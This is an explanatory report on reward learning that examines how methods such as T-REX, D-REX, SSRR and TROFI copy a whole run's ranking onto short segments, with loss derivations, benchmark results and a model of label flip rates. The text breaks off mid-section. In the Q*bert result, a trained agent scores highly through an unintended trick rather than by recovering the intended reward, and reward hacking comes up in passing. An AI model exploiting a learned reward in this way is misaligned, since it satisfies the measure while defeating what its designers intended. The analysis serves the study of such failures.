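# Labelling Short Segments by the Trajectory They Came From in Reward Learning

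## What does it mean to label a segment by the trajectory it came from?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which designers use people's judgments to work out what an artificial agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model, should do. The designers usually can't write a formula for good behaviour, so they ask people to judge examples of behaviour and fit a function that gives higher numbers to the behaviour people preferred. They then train the agent to get high numbers from that function.

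People often judge a whole run, saying for example that one game went better than another or that a robot failed to fold a shirt, but the reward function has to score each moment of the run. A common shortcut is to cut the run into short segments and give each one the person's judgment of the whole. This requires no extra labelling from people, but some of the resulting labels are wrong.

### Twelve recordings of a game

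Suppose a person watches twelve recordings of a video game, played by people of varying skill, and ranks them from worst to best. Each recording is a *trajectory*, the sequence of game states and player actions in one complete run. A *segment* is a short contiguous piece of a trajectory, such as steps 300 to 349.

A *reward* is a number attached to a single step, and a *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or a segment. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The formulas below leave it out. In the game, the true reward might be points scored, but the person ranking the recordings need not know the points. Researchers usually assume that people have some reward in mind, perhaps one they couldn't put into words, and rank by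 its total. The computer receives only the *ranking*, the order of the twelve recordings.

A *reward model* is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes in a step and returns a predicted reward. Researchers fit it so that its predicted returns reproduce the person's order. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a new agent on the predictions one step at a time, so the score of each step matters. A reward model can put all twelve games in the right order and still give high rewards to the wrong steps, and the agent will learn from those rewards. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a trajectory made it good or bad.

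### From an order to a loss

Most of this work gets from an order to numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Take two trajectories, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, where the person ranked $\tau_j$ higher. Write $G(\tau)$ for the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts along a trajectory:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r_\theta(s)$$

The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability of the person's preference at

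$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{G(\tau_j)}}{e^{G(\tau_i)} + e^{G(\tau_j)}}$$

and the *Bradley–Terry loss* adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all the ranked pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$$

Here $s$ is the state at one step, $\hat r_\theta(s)$ is the reward the model predicts for it, and $\theta$ is the set of network weights. The sum over $s \in \tau$ covers every step of the trajectory, so $G(\tau)$ is the trajectory's predicted return. The symbol $\prec$ means "ranked below". The exponentials make both quantities positive, and the division turns them into a probability. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss small.

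The predicted probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other depends only on the difference between their predicted returns, and is one half when the returns are equal. If the preferred trajectory's predicted return is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it is lower by 2, the pair adds 2.13. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

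A strict ranking rules out some bad reward models. A model that returns zero everywhere assigns every pair a probability of one half, so it can't explain any ordering, as Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. But very different models can have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards. A model that spreads a game's predicted return evenly over a thousand steps has the same loss as one that puts the same total on the last step. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons fix a relative order and do not uniquely identify the reward of each step. This is true for short clips as well as for full games.

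### The one change that copying makes

Copying keeps the formula and changes what goes into the sums. Pick two trajectories with $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$, cut a segment $\sigma_i$ from the worse one and a segment $\sigma_j$ of the same length from the better one, and use

$$-\log \frac{e^{G(\sigma_j)}}{e^{G(\sigma_i)} + e^{G(\sigma_j)}}, \qquad G(\sigma) = \sum_{s \in \sigma} \hat r_\theta(s)$$

The sums now cover perhaps 50 steps instead of 1,000. The label that marks $\sigma_j$ as the better of the two still comes from the complete recordings, and nobody has compared the segments themselves. This is an *inherited label*. The two segments must be the same length because the model adds up rewards over time, and a longer segment could have a higher total just because it has more steps.

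Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) train their T-REX algorithm this way in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, and they call the resulting labels noisy and "only weakly supervised". The labels are noisy because a segment from the better game can score less than a segment from the worse one. Suppose the better game ends with 900 points and the worse one with 600, but the player scores nothing during 50 steps of the better game and 80 points during 50 steps of the worse one. If those two segments are paired, the inherited label ranks the scoreless segment higher. The *flip rate* is the share of segment pairs whose inherited label contradicts the true order of their returns.

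If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as enemies hit and lives lost, each ranked pair of trajectories rules out half of the possible directions for the weights, namely those that would give the worse trajectory the higher return. Each inherited label also rules out half of the directions, based on two segments. The true weights are among those ruled out only if the label is flipped. The Bradley–Terry loss makes these constraints soft, so a wrong label pulls the fit away from the true weights without excluding them.

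### Why copying tempts

Twelve ranked trajectories give 66 pairs. In general, $N$ trajectories give at most $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) states as the maximum number of pairwise labels. Sixty-six examples are very few for training a neural network that takes a game's pixels as input.

A 1,000-step trajectory has 951 places where a 50-step segment can start, so two such trajectories contain 951 × 951 = 904,401 segment pairs, and all 66 pairs of trajectories contain almost 60 million. A program can label every one without human help. The contractors who compared one- to two-second clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer on average. At that pace, labelling the segment pairs from just two trajectories would take between 750 and 1,260 hours. In practice, a small sample is enough to train on. Brown and colleagues used 5,000 random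 pairs of 50-step segments for their simulated robots, whose runs lasted 1,000 steps, and 6,000 segment pairs for most of their Atari games, cut from twelve full episodes per game.

These labels add no information about the person's wishes beyond what the ranking contains, because a few lines of code can generate them all from the recordings and the ranking. The 904,401 labels from two trajectories all repeat one answer. The ranking itself contains little information. Twelve recordings can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so a ranking of them holds less than 29 bits. It orders 66 pairs of recordings, but the eleven comparisons between neighbours in the list determine the rest.

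The segments are also less varied than you might expect from their number, because many of them overlap. Two 50-step segments that start one step apart share 49 steps. A 1,000-step trajectory can be divided into only 20 segments that don't overlap, so two such trajectories give 400 pairs with one segment from each.

Copying does add the assumption that a piece of a better run is probably better than a piece of a worse one. This pushes the reward model to find signs of quality throughout the run. A reward model that puts a game's whole return on its last step could fit the ranking of full trajectories perfectly, but it fails on segments, because 99.8% of the segment pairs contain neither game's last step, and for those it can only predict a probability of one half. Penalizing such a model is sensible for games in which good players do better all along. But if the final move decides the game,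 that model is correct, and copying drives training away from it.

### Copying, dividing and asking

There are two other ways to turn judgments of trajectories into scores for their parts, and the rest of this report compares all three throughout.

**Copying** gives the trajectory's label to its segments. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), which learns rewards from ranked game and robot data, still does this, training on partial trajectories and citing the T-REX paper as its model. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses a milder version. It randomly crops short clips that a teacher has already compared and keeps the original preference, on the reasoning that a person would probably not change their mind over a slightly shifted or resized clip. This is much safer than copying a full game's label to a twentieth of the game. A closely related method in language-model training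 gives every token (a word or piece of a word) the same credit from the outcome of the whole response, as *ForkGRPO* (2026) describes. The same operation also appears in the older literature on multiple-instance learning, where the trajectory would be a "bag" and its segments "instances".

**Dividing** keeps the label on the whole trajectory and uses a model to estimate each part's share. The Bradley–Terry loss on full trajectories does this implicitly, since it constrains the total reward and training determines how that total is split across steps. Other methods divide explicitly. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which studies language models that call outside tools, measures how much each segment changed the estimated chance of success. The segments' credits add up to what the whole trajectory would have received. Dividing gives no segment a false label, but there are still only 66 comparisons,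 and many different divisions fit them equally well.

**Asking** means showing people the segments, as Christiano and colleagues did. Every answer they collected was new information, but asking takes human time and loses some context. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off. Longer recordings give the judge more context but leave a credit-assignment problem, while judgments on small pieces are easier to learn from but often tedious or impractical to give. People also may not judge a short clip by its total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) elicits preferences over whole trajectories, citing work by Knox and colleagues from 2022 in which regret, or how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards in a segment did. If so, even an honest preference between two segments need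 not match the order of their returns.

The boundaries between trajectory, segment and step feedback are not strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) varies the number of segments per episode from one, which gives the learner feedback on the whole trajectory, to one per step, which gives it an ordinary reward. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, trains on both rewards for single video frames and preferences between whole trajectories.

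### Rankings, scores and success labels

The experiments on copying use three kinds of judgment, and cutting up the trajectory does not affect them all in the same way. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relative feedback, which compares two or more runs, from absolute feedback, which concerns one run. A ranking is relative. A *score*, such as 900 points or four stars, is absolute, and so is a *success label*, which records only whether the run achieved its goal.

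Sorting turns scores into a ranking but discards the margins, so 900 against 600 gets the same label as 601 against 600. Success labels order only some of the pairs. If five of the twelve runs succeeded and seven failed, 35 of the 66 pairs have an order and 31 don't. Ratings in several classes order more pairs than success labels do, but fewer than a full ranking. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) draws one trajectory from each class, which gives a strict ranking as long as the ratings are correct.

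Copying a ranking yields a comparison between two segments. Copying a success label marks every segment of a successful run as a success, including those from before the robot had touched anything. Copying a total score might give a 50-step segment 900 points, which it plainly did not earn, so the score can only serve as a grade for the whole trajectory. Some robotics researchers instead change the label when they cut the recording. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe RoboReward, which clips episodes short and trains its model to give the clipped version partial credit. They also warn that the way researchers construct labels decides which differences a reward model learns to preserve.

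The rankings in these experiments often come from rewards rather than human judgments. Brown and colleagues ordered most of their trajectories by the true returns, which the simulator supplies, and Sestini and colleagues used the episode rewards stored in their datasets. These experiments are therefore a weak test of how the methods handle human rankings, but they are convenient for studying the copying of labels from trajectories to segments. Because the order of the trajectories is correct by construction, any wrong label on a pair of segments must come from the copying.

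## How does T-REX do it, and how well do the learned rewards work?

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) brought label copying into deep reward learning. Brown and colleagues designed it so that agents could outperform the demonstrator. Earlier methods looked for a reward function under which the demonstrations were close to optimal, so an agent trained on that reward could do little better than the demonstrator. T-REX instead looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. If the ranking favours faster running, an agent can learn to run faster than in any of the demonstrations.

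T-REX fits a neural network to thousands of segment pairs with inherited labels, then freezes the network and trains a new agent to maximize the predicted reward. The network needs only observations, such as images of the screen, not the demonstrator's actions.

T-REX worked on most of the robots and games that Brown and colleagues tried, and the agent often got more than double the best demonstration's score. But some of those scores are weak evidence for copying a trajectory's label to its segments, because an agent could have reached them with a much cruder reward.

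### Three simulated robots

The first tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator that have to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the agent, after every five training steps and recorded one 1,000-step run from each. T-REX received only the worst 9 to 40 of these runs, depending on the test.

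To limit overfitting, T-REX trained five networks on different random segment pairs and rewarded the agent with the average of their rescaled outputs. The agent also received the simulator's usual penalty for effort, which did not produce forward motion by itself.

When T-REX was trained on the nine worst HalfCheetah runs, its agent covered a distance of 46.9, while the best demonstration covered 12.5. With 24 better runs, the agent covered 143.4 and the best demonstration 89.9. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1. On Hopper, T-REX was trained on nine runs with a best distance of 3.7, and its agent covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 covered by an agent trained on the true reward.

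T-REX did badly on Ant. Its agent covered only 7.3 after being given 40 runs, the best of which covered 54.6. An agent trained on the true reward covered 182.2. Brown and colleagues link the poor result to a weaker correlation between predicted and true returns on Ant. All these figures are averages over 25 trials, from five training runs.

### Atari and the start-time rule

The twelve episodes for each of the eight Atari games also came from successive checkpoints. Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen. In seven of the games they trained on segments of 50 to 100 observations.

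They did not pair these segments freely. They first cut a segment from the worse episode, starting at some time $t_i$, and then cut one from the better episode with a start time $t_j$ that satisfied

$$t_i \le t_j$$

so the better episode's segment never started earlier. They found that this worked better than random pairing, though they give no figures for the comparison, and they suggest two reasons. The rule removes pairs that set a late part of a worse game against an early part of a better one. It also encourages the network to predict more reward as the game progresses.

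The first reason is to avoid wrong labels. If points come faster late in a game, the end of a poor game can outscore the opening of a good one, and copying the games' ranking to these segments would label the pair the wrong way round.

The second reason has a drawback. If two episodes are equally long and every permitted start is equally likely, the better episode's segment starts about a quarter of a game later on average. A network can therefore reduce its loss by detecting how far the game has progressed, whether or not it learns anything about good play. Elapsed time becomes a confounded feature, because it correlates with better labels without making the play better.

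Some of the learned rewards are consistent with detecting progress through the game. In Space Invaders, the observation with the lowest predicted reward was the start of a game, with every alien alive. The observation with the highest had no aliens left, a state that no demonstration had reached. In Breakout, the lowest-reward observation had no bricks destroyed, and the highest-reward one had many destroyed. Rewarding progress is useful in these games because the goal is to clear the screen.

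Enduro, a racing game, was the exception: an agent trained on rewards learned from short segments scored no points. Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of full episodes, shortened by keeping only every third to sixth frame or so, and the agent then scored 587. Each label now applied to almost the whole episode the network received, so Enduro's result in the table below does not show that copying a trajectory's label to short segments works.

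### Atari scores

The table gives the T-REX results with the true ranking, followed by the results of two other tests. In one, crowd workers ranked the episodes. In the other, the agent received one point of reward for every step it survived instead of a learned reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
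| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 | 624 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. These are best-case figures, because Brown and colleagues trained three agents per game from different random seeds and reported the best of the three, averaged over 30 trials. A typical run may have done worse, and the paper doesn't give the spread.

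The agent scored nothing in Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. Pong counts as a success in the table, but the agent still lost on average. Its reward model had overfitted to the weak demonstrations and predicted higher returns for long games that neither side clearly won.

Conversely, a high score in the game doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate. On Q*bert, the predicted returns matched the true ones poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

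### How much comes from staying alive?

Brown and colleagues put the predicted rewards through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before passing them to the Atari agent. Every step then earns a positive reward, so an agent that survives longer collects more reward even if the reward network has learned nothing.

In a follow-up paper from the same year, Brown and colleagues checked whether this alone could explain good scores. They trained agents with a constant reward of 1 per step, and the last column of the table shows those agents' scores. The training used the same algorithm and number of frames (50 million) as for the T-REX agents, so the two sets of scores are roughly comparable.

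The constant survival bonus beat T-REX on Beam Rider, 5,584 to 3,336, and got about half of T-REX's score on Q*bert, so these two games are poor evidence that the network learned anything useful from the copied labels. Enduro isn't evidence for copying either, because T-REX used full episodes there. The best Atari evidence for copying comes from Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where the learned reward beat both the demonstrations and the survival bonus.

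Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with a method that asks for new comparisons. They used scores that Ibarz and colleagues had published in 2018 for a system that used 3,400 preference labels, which a program generated from the true reward while the agent trained. Of the seven games with scores for both, the 2018 system did better on four, including Hero (35,000 against 0) and Pong (19 against −2), where the margins were wide. T-REX did better on Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest.

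T-REX and the 2018 system are hard to compare directly because the 2018 system used a different learning algorithm and demonstrations that were on average 38 times better. Still, T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons per game, about a fiftieth as many as the 2018 system.

### What happens when the ranking is wrong

The results so far used perfect rankings. To see how much error T-REX tolerates, Brown and colleagues took the nine worst Hopper runs and randomly swapped neighbours in the ranking. They measured the error as the share of pairs of runs in the wrong order, and repeated the experiment nine times at each error level. T-REX held up fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong, which is five or six of the 36 possible pairs.

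They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to watch the Atari episodes two at a time and choose the better one. They collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped a pair if there was a tie or if the most common answer was "Not Sure", which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The main text gives the accuracy of the crowd's answers as 63% to 88%, but this range leaves out Enduro, which the appendix lists at 58.6%. The agent scored 0.03 on Enduro.

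The crowd's accuracy was too similar in Beam Rider, where T-REX worked, and Enduro, where it failed, to show that T-REX fails below about 63% accuracy. The crowd got 34 pairs right in both games, with 20 wrong in Beam Rider and 24 wrong in Enduro. A more likely explanation for the different results is the survival bonus, which helps a lot in Beam Rider but not in Enduro, where a player can sit idle without ending the episode early. Brown and colleagues don't test this explanation.

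Scores were also higher with crowd rankings than with perfect rankings in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Wrong rankings are unlikely to help, so the differences probably come from luck in training.

Both tests put errors into the ranking of *trajectories*. The paper never measures the flip rate of the segment labels. If the ranking puts two episodes in the wrong order, every segment pair from those episodes gets the opposite label, including the pairs that a correct ranking would have mislabelled. These errors push consistently in the wrong direction. Under a correct ranking, flips are scattered among mostly correct labels, at least when the better run is better throughout. The tolerance for wrong segment labels could therefore be higher or lower than the 15% tolerance for wrong trajectory pairs.

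### Why training checkpoints suit copying

Most of these experiments used demonstrations from successive checkpoints of one agent, which probably makes copying look better than it would on other data. This is an inference, since Brown and colleagues did not run a comparison that changed only the source of the demonstrations.

A checkpoint's skill stays the same throughout a run, so if one checkpoint runs faster than another, it will usually run faster in any given 50 steps. Of the 24 HalfCheetah demonstrations, the ninth-worst covered an average of 0.6 per 50 steps, and the best covered 4.5. Almost any segment of the best run should beat almost any segment of the ninth-worst, so nearly all of the copied labels will be right. Neighbouring checkpoints are harder to tell apart, but if their runs are almost equally good, a wrong label does less harm.

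Checkpoints also have a natural order. Brown and colleagues tried ranking the robot runs by when the agent produced them, instead of by return, and T-REX did about as well on most tests. With 24 HalfCheetah runs, T-REX's agent covered 154.7, against 143.4 with the true ranking. With 18 Hopper runs it did worse, covering 11.2 instead of 15.8.

People play differently from checkpoints. A person can play well for most of a game and lose it with one mistake, in which case most segments of the losing game show good play but are labelled as bad.

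Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on recordings of novice human players in five games, ranked by true score. The agent outscored the best human in Q*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best human scored 1,360. So giving segments their trajectory's label can work when the demonstrations don't come from training checkpoints. Brown and colleagues blame the two failures on maze navigation and competing objectives. Hero has these too, and T-REX failed there with demonstrations from checkpoints.

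### Rankings made from noise

The follow-up paper removes the human ranking. Its method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), first uses behavioural cloning to train an agent to imitate a few unranked demonstrations. It then deliberately makes the imitator worse by having it take a random action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behaviour, so it ranks runs with less noise higher.

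Brown and colleagues then trained on segments as in T-REX, with a few changes. For the robots, they used segments of up to 50 steps and discarded any pair of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because pairs with such close noise levels made training unstable. For Atari, they used 40,000 pairs of segments of 50 to 200 frames and kept the start-time rule.

A D-REX label can be wrong because a noisier run happens to score higher than a cleaner one. It can also be wrong when the runs are ranked correctly, if the segment from the better run is the worse of the two. But random actions occur throughout a run, so the damage is spread over all its segments. Checkpoints are convenient for the same reason.

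D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all except Pong, where it scored −9.5 against the demonstration's 14. The D-REX scores are again the best of three seeds. On Enduro it scored 248, against 134 for the best demonstration, and the paper describes no switch to full episodes for that game, so short segments can work there. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one plausible reason short segments worked here is that D-REX used only five noise levels on Atari, from 2% to 100% random actions. Runs that far apart in quality should produce fewer wrong labels.

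The paper also has a theorem that seems to make copying unnecessary. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each correct comparison rules out a random half of the remaining candidates for the weights. Removing a fraction $x$ of the wrong candidates then takes

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1-x}$$

comparisons. For 99% this is 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough, and a ranking of twelve episodes provides 66. But a network that learns from pixels doesn't start with a short list of known features. It has to learn which patterns on the screen matter, and for that it needs many varied examples. This is probably the main benefit of copying.

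### A share of the return instead of a copied order

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object that D-REX uses noise levels only to rank runs, so its labels show which of two runs had more noise but not how much more. For example, runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise get the same labels as runs with 0%, 1% and 100%.

They prove what follows for three runs with predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, in order of increasing noise. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, the part of the Bradley–Terry loss that depends on the middle run is

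$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r_2-r_1}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{\,r_3-r_2}\right)$$

The first term pushes $r_2$ down and the second pushes it up, and they balance at the midpoint, $r_2 = (r_1+r_3)/2$, where the loss is lowest. A run with 1% noise should score nearly as well as one with none, but this minimum puts its predicted return halfway between those of the noise-free run and pure noise.

The proof is correct for three full runs whose predicted returns can take any value. It applies less well to segments. If 1% noise barely changes the behaviour, segments from the two runs look alike, and copying the runs' ranking to the segments labels them the wrong way round almost half the time. The loss is then lowest when the two runs get similar scores. The wrong labels are useful here because their frequency reflects how close the two runs are. This is an inference from the form of the loss, and neither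 paper tests it. D-REX also loses some of this information on the robots by discarding runs with similar noise levels.

Chen and colleagues' own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), replaces the ranking with an estimated return. It learns a rough reward from the demonstrations, uses that to score runs at many noise levels, and fits an S-shaped curve $f(\eta)$ that gives the expected return at noise level $\eta$. It then trains the final reward model to match the curve. A segment $\sigma$ of a run $\tau$ gets a share of the run's estimated return in proportion to its length, with the loss

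$$\left( G(\sigma) - \frac{|\sigma|}{|\tau|}\, f(\eta) \right)^2$$

where $|\sigma|$ and $|\tau|$ are the numbers of steps. If a 1,000-step run has an estimated return of 900, every 50-step segment gets a target of 45, including a segment that earned nothing. This is still a form of copying, since each segment inherits the average of its run. But the targets for segments that together make up the run add up to the right total, and the segments can be much longer. Chen and colleagues used 50 to 500 steps out of 1,000.

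SSRR's predicted returns correlated with the true ones at 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant. The correlations for the original D-REX were 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62. Much of that gap comes from the training runs, because SSRR also used a better method of generating noisy ones. When Chen and colleagues gave D-REX the same runs, its correlation rose to 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.88 on Hopper, not far below SSRR's, but fell to 0.20 on Ant. Only the Ant result strongly supports the view that the ranking itself was the problem.

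The T-REX researchers also switched off the rule that ends a Hopper or Ant run when the robot falls. They explain that with the rule on, any constant positive reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward, the same problem as with the survival bonus in Atari.

### Copying since 2025

In TROFI, Sestini and colleagues combine T-REX's reward learning with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. Their segments have a fixed length and start at random points, and the paper does not mention a start-time rule.

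| Method | Segments | What the segment inherits | Start-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, robots | 50 steps | Order of the runs by return | None described |
| T-REX, Atari except Enduro | 50–100 observations | Order of the episodes by return | Yes |
| D-REX, robots | Up to 50 steps | Order by noise level, close pairs dropped | None described |
| D-REX, Atari | 50–200 frames | Order by noise level | Yes |
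| SSRR, robots | 50–500 steps | Share of an estimated return | Not needed |
| TROFI | Fixed length | Order of the runs by return | None described |

On twelve standard sets of robot recordings, TROFI's normalized scores added up to 1,017, compared with 992 for the same algorithm with the true reward. The total fell to 436 with a constant reward and 300 with random rewards, so the learned reward clearly mattered here. Ranking only 5% of the runs, which meant ten runs for one Hopper dataset, usually lowered scores only slightly. However, the main scores use whichever number of ranked runs had worked best in preliminary experiments.

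Sestini and colleagues argue that a learned reward could beat the true one because it made future rewards easier for the algorithm to estimate from a fixed dataset. When they rescaled the true reward on one HalfCheetah dataset to look more like the learned one, the agent's performance improved. A higher score therefore doesn't show that copying had recovered the true reward more exactly.

TROFI did worse than training on the true reward on one walking-robot dataset, scoring 53 against 78. On a set of robot-hand tasks it totalled 128, far below the 707 from plain imitation, but training on the true reward gave only 124. Replacing TROFI's offline algorithm with a different one raised the total to 588, so the reward model was probably not the main problem.

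Sestini and colleagues also tested wrong rankings by randomly moving 20% of the ranked runs to other positions. The score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset, which is reassuring because a constant reward scored only 40.0 there. In a 3D game it fell from 34.5 to 33.8, but this means little because a constant reward already scored 33.1. Like the T-REX tests, this test changes the order of full runs and does not measure the flip rate.

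More recent work criticizes T-REX mostly for reasons other than how it labels segments. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects to the cost of expert rankings, to D-REX's assumption that more noise always means worse behaviour, and to training an agent on a frozen reward model. The agent can reach states that no demonstration contained, where the model's predictions may be wrong, so the paper's method keeps updating its scoring model on new data from the agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a counterexample to the loss that T-REX and D-REX share, using a problem with one state and three actions. Each run lasts a single step and can't be cut into segments, so the objection is to learning from rankings, not to copying a trajectory's label onto its segments.

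Other recent methods label the full trajectory. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* fits the predicted returns of full trajectories to their ranks. A ranking baseline in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) sums known features over each full trajectory and learns from the totals. The baseline's trajectories still come from checkpoints of an agent trained on the true reward.

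## What kinds of errors do inherited labels contain?

How often an inherited label is wrong depends mostly on how much the two runs differ in quality, relative to how much quality varies within each run.

### A simple model of the flip rate

Suppose the true reward at each step varies randomly and independently around an average that is constant within each run. The standard deviation of a step's reward is $s$ in both runs, and the better run's average is higher by $\delta$. Let $D$ be the return of an $L$-step segment from the better run minus the return of an $L$-step segment from the worse run.

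On average $D$ is $L\delta$, because the gap adds up over $L$ steps. Its variance is $2Ls^2$, because $2L$ independent steps go into it. The inherited label is wrong when $D$ is negative. If $D$ follows a normal distribution, the flip rate is

$$P(D<0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{L\delta}{s\sqrt{2L}}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{L}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table sets $s = 1$.

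| Gap per step, $\delta$ | Segment length, $L$ | Correlation between neighbouring steps | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.9 | 35% |

With a gap of 0.1 points per step, the better of two 1,000-step runs finishes about 100 points ahead, while chance typically moves each run's total by only about 32. This leaves little doubt about which full run is better, but 31% of the labels on 50-step segments are wrong. Longer segments reduce the error rate slowly, because the gap grows relative to the noise only with the square root of segment length. Reducing the error rate to 5% would require segments of about 540 steps, more than half the run.

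The last two rows don't assume that steps are independent. In most games and robot tasks, consecutive moments are similar, so a good step usually has good neighbours. If neighbouring steps correlate at 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, a 50-step segment averages out chance about as well as three independent steps would. The 31% then rises to 45%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

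These numbers are only an illustration. The formula treats $\delta$ as a gap in long-run averages, whereas a ranking by return compares the totals of two particular runs. The flip rate must therefore be zero when the segment is the whole run, but the formula gives 1.3% at 1,000 steps. The error is small for short segments, and correcting it lowers the 50-step rate only from 30.9% to 30.4%.

### Which comparisons come out wrong

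The same model shows how errors depend on the true difference between two segments. Take all the segment pairs from two runs whose returns differ by exactly $d$, in either direction. Comparing how often $D = -d$ and $D = +d$ occur gives the share with a wrong label:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta d / s^2}}$$

For a given difference in return between two segments, the error rate does not depend on segment length. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the label is wrong half the time when the two returns are equal, 27% of the time when they differ by 10, and 12% of the time when they differ by 20. A typical difference between 50-step segments is about 10, so copying often gets clear cases wrong as well as close ones.

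This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with returns multiplied by $\delta/s^2$. Taken one at a time, labels copied from a single pair of runs would look just like the answers of a person who had watched the segments and chosen with Bradley–Terry noise. The Bradley–Terry loss assumes this kind of noise, so copying is justified in this idealized case.

### When one step decides the run

The model spreads reward over the whole run, but in many tasks a few steps determine the outcome. Suppose two 1,000-step runs earn no reward except for a single point that the better run scores halfway through. A 50-step segment can start at 951 places, and only 50 of them (5.3%) produce a segment containing that step. In the other 94.7% of segment pairs, both segments have a return of zero, but the inherited label still ranks the one from the better run higher.

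The flip rate is zero even though almost 19 in 20 labels rank one segment above an equal one. Such labels don't count as flipped, because equal segments have no true order to contradict.

Now let the better run score twice and the worse run once, with the scores far from each other and from the ends of the runs:

| Which segment contains a score | Share of pairs | Inherited label |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better run's | 10.0% | Correct |
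| Only the worse run's | 4.7% | Flipped |
| Both or neither | 85.3% | Ranks two equal segments |

Only 14.7% of the pairs have a true order, so a flip rate of 4.7% across all pairs means that about a third of the ordered pairs are labelled wrongly. For tasks with rare rewards, the flip rate alone is a poor summary of label quality, and researchers would need to report the share of ties as well.

### How copied errors differ from random flips

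Errors in inherited labels are more systematic than the errors researchers often introduce to test a reward-learning method, which they create by flipping a fixed share of correct labels at random.

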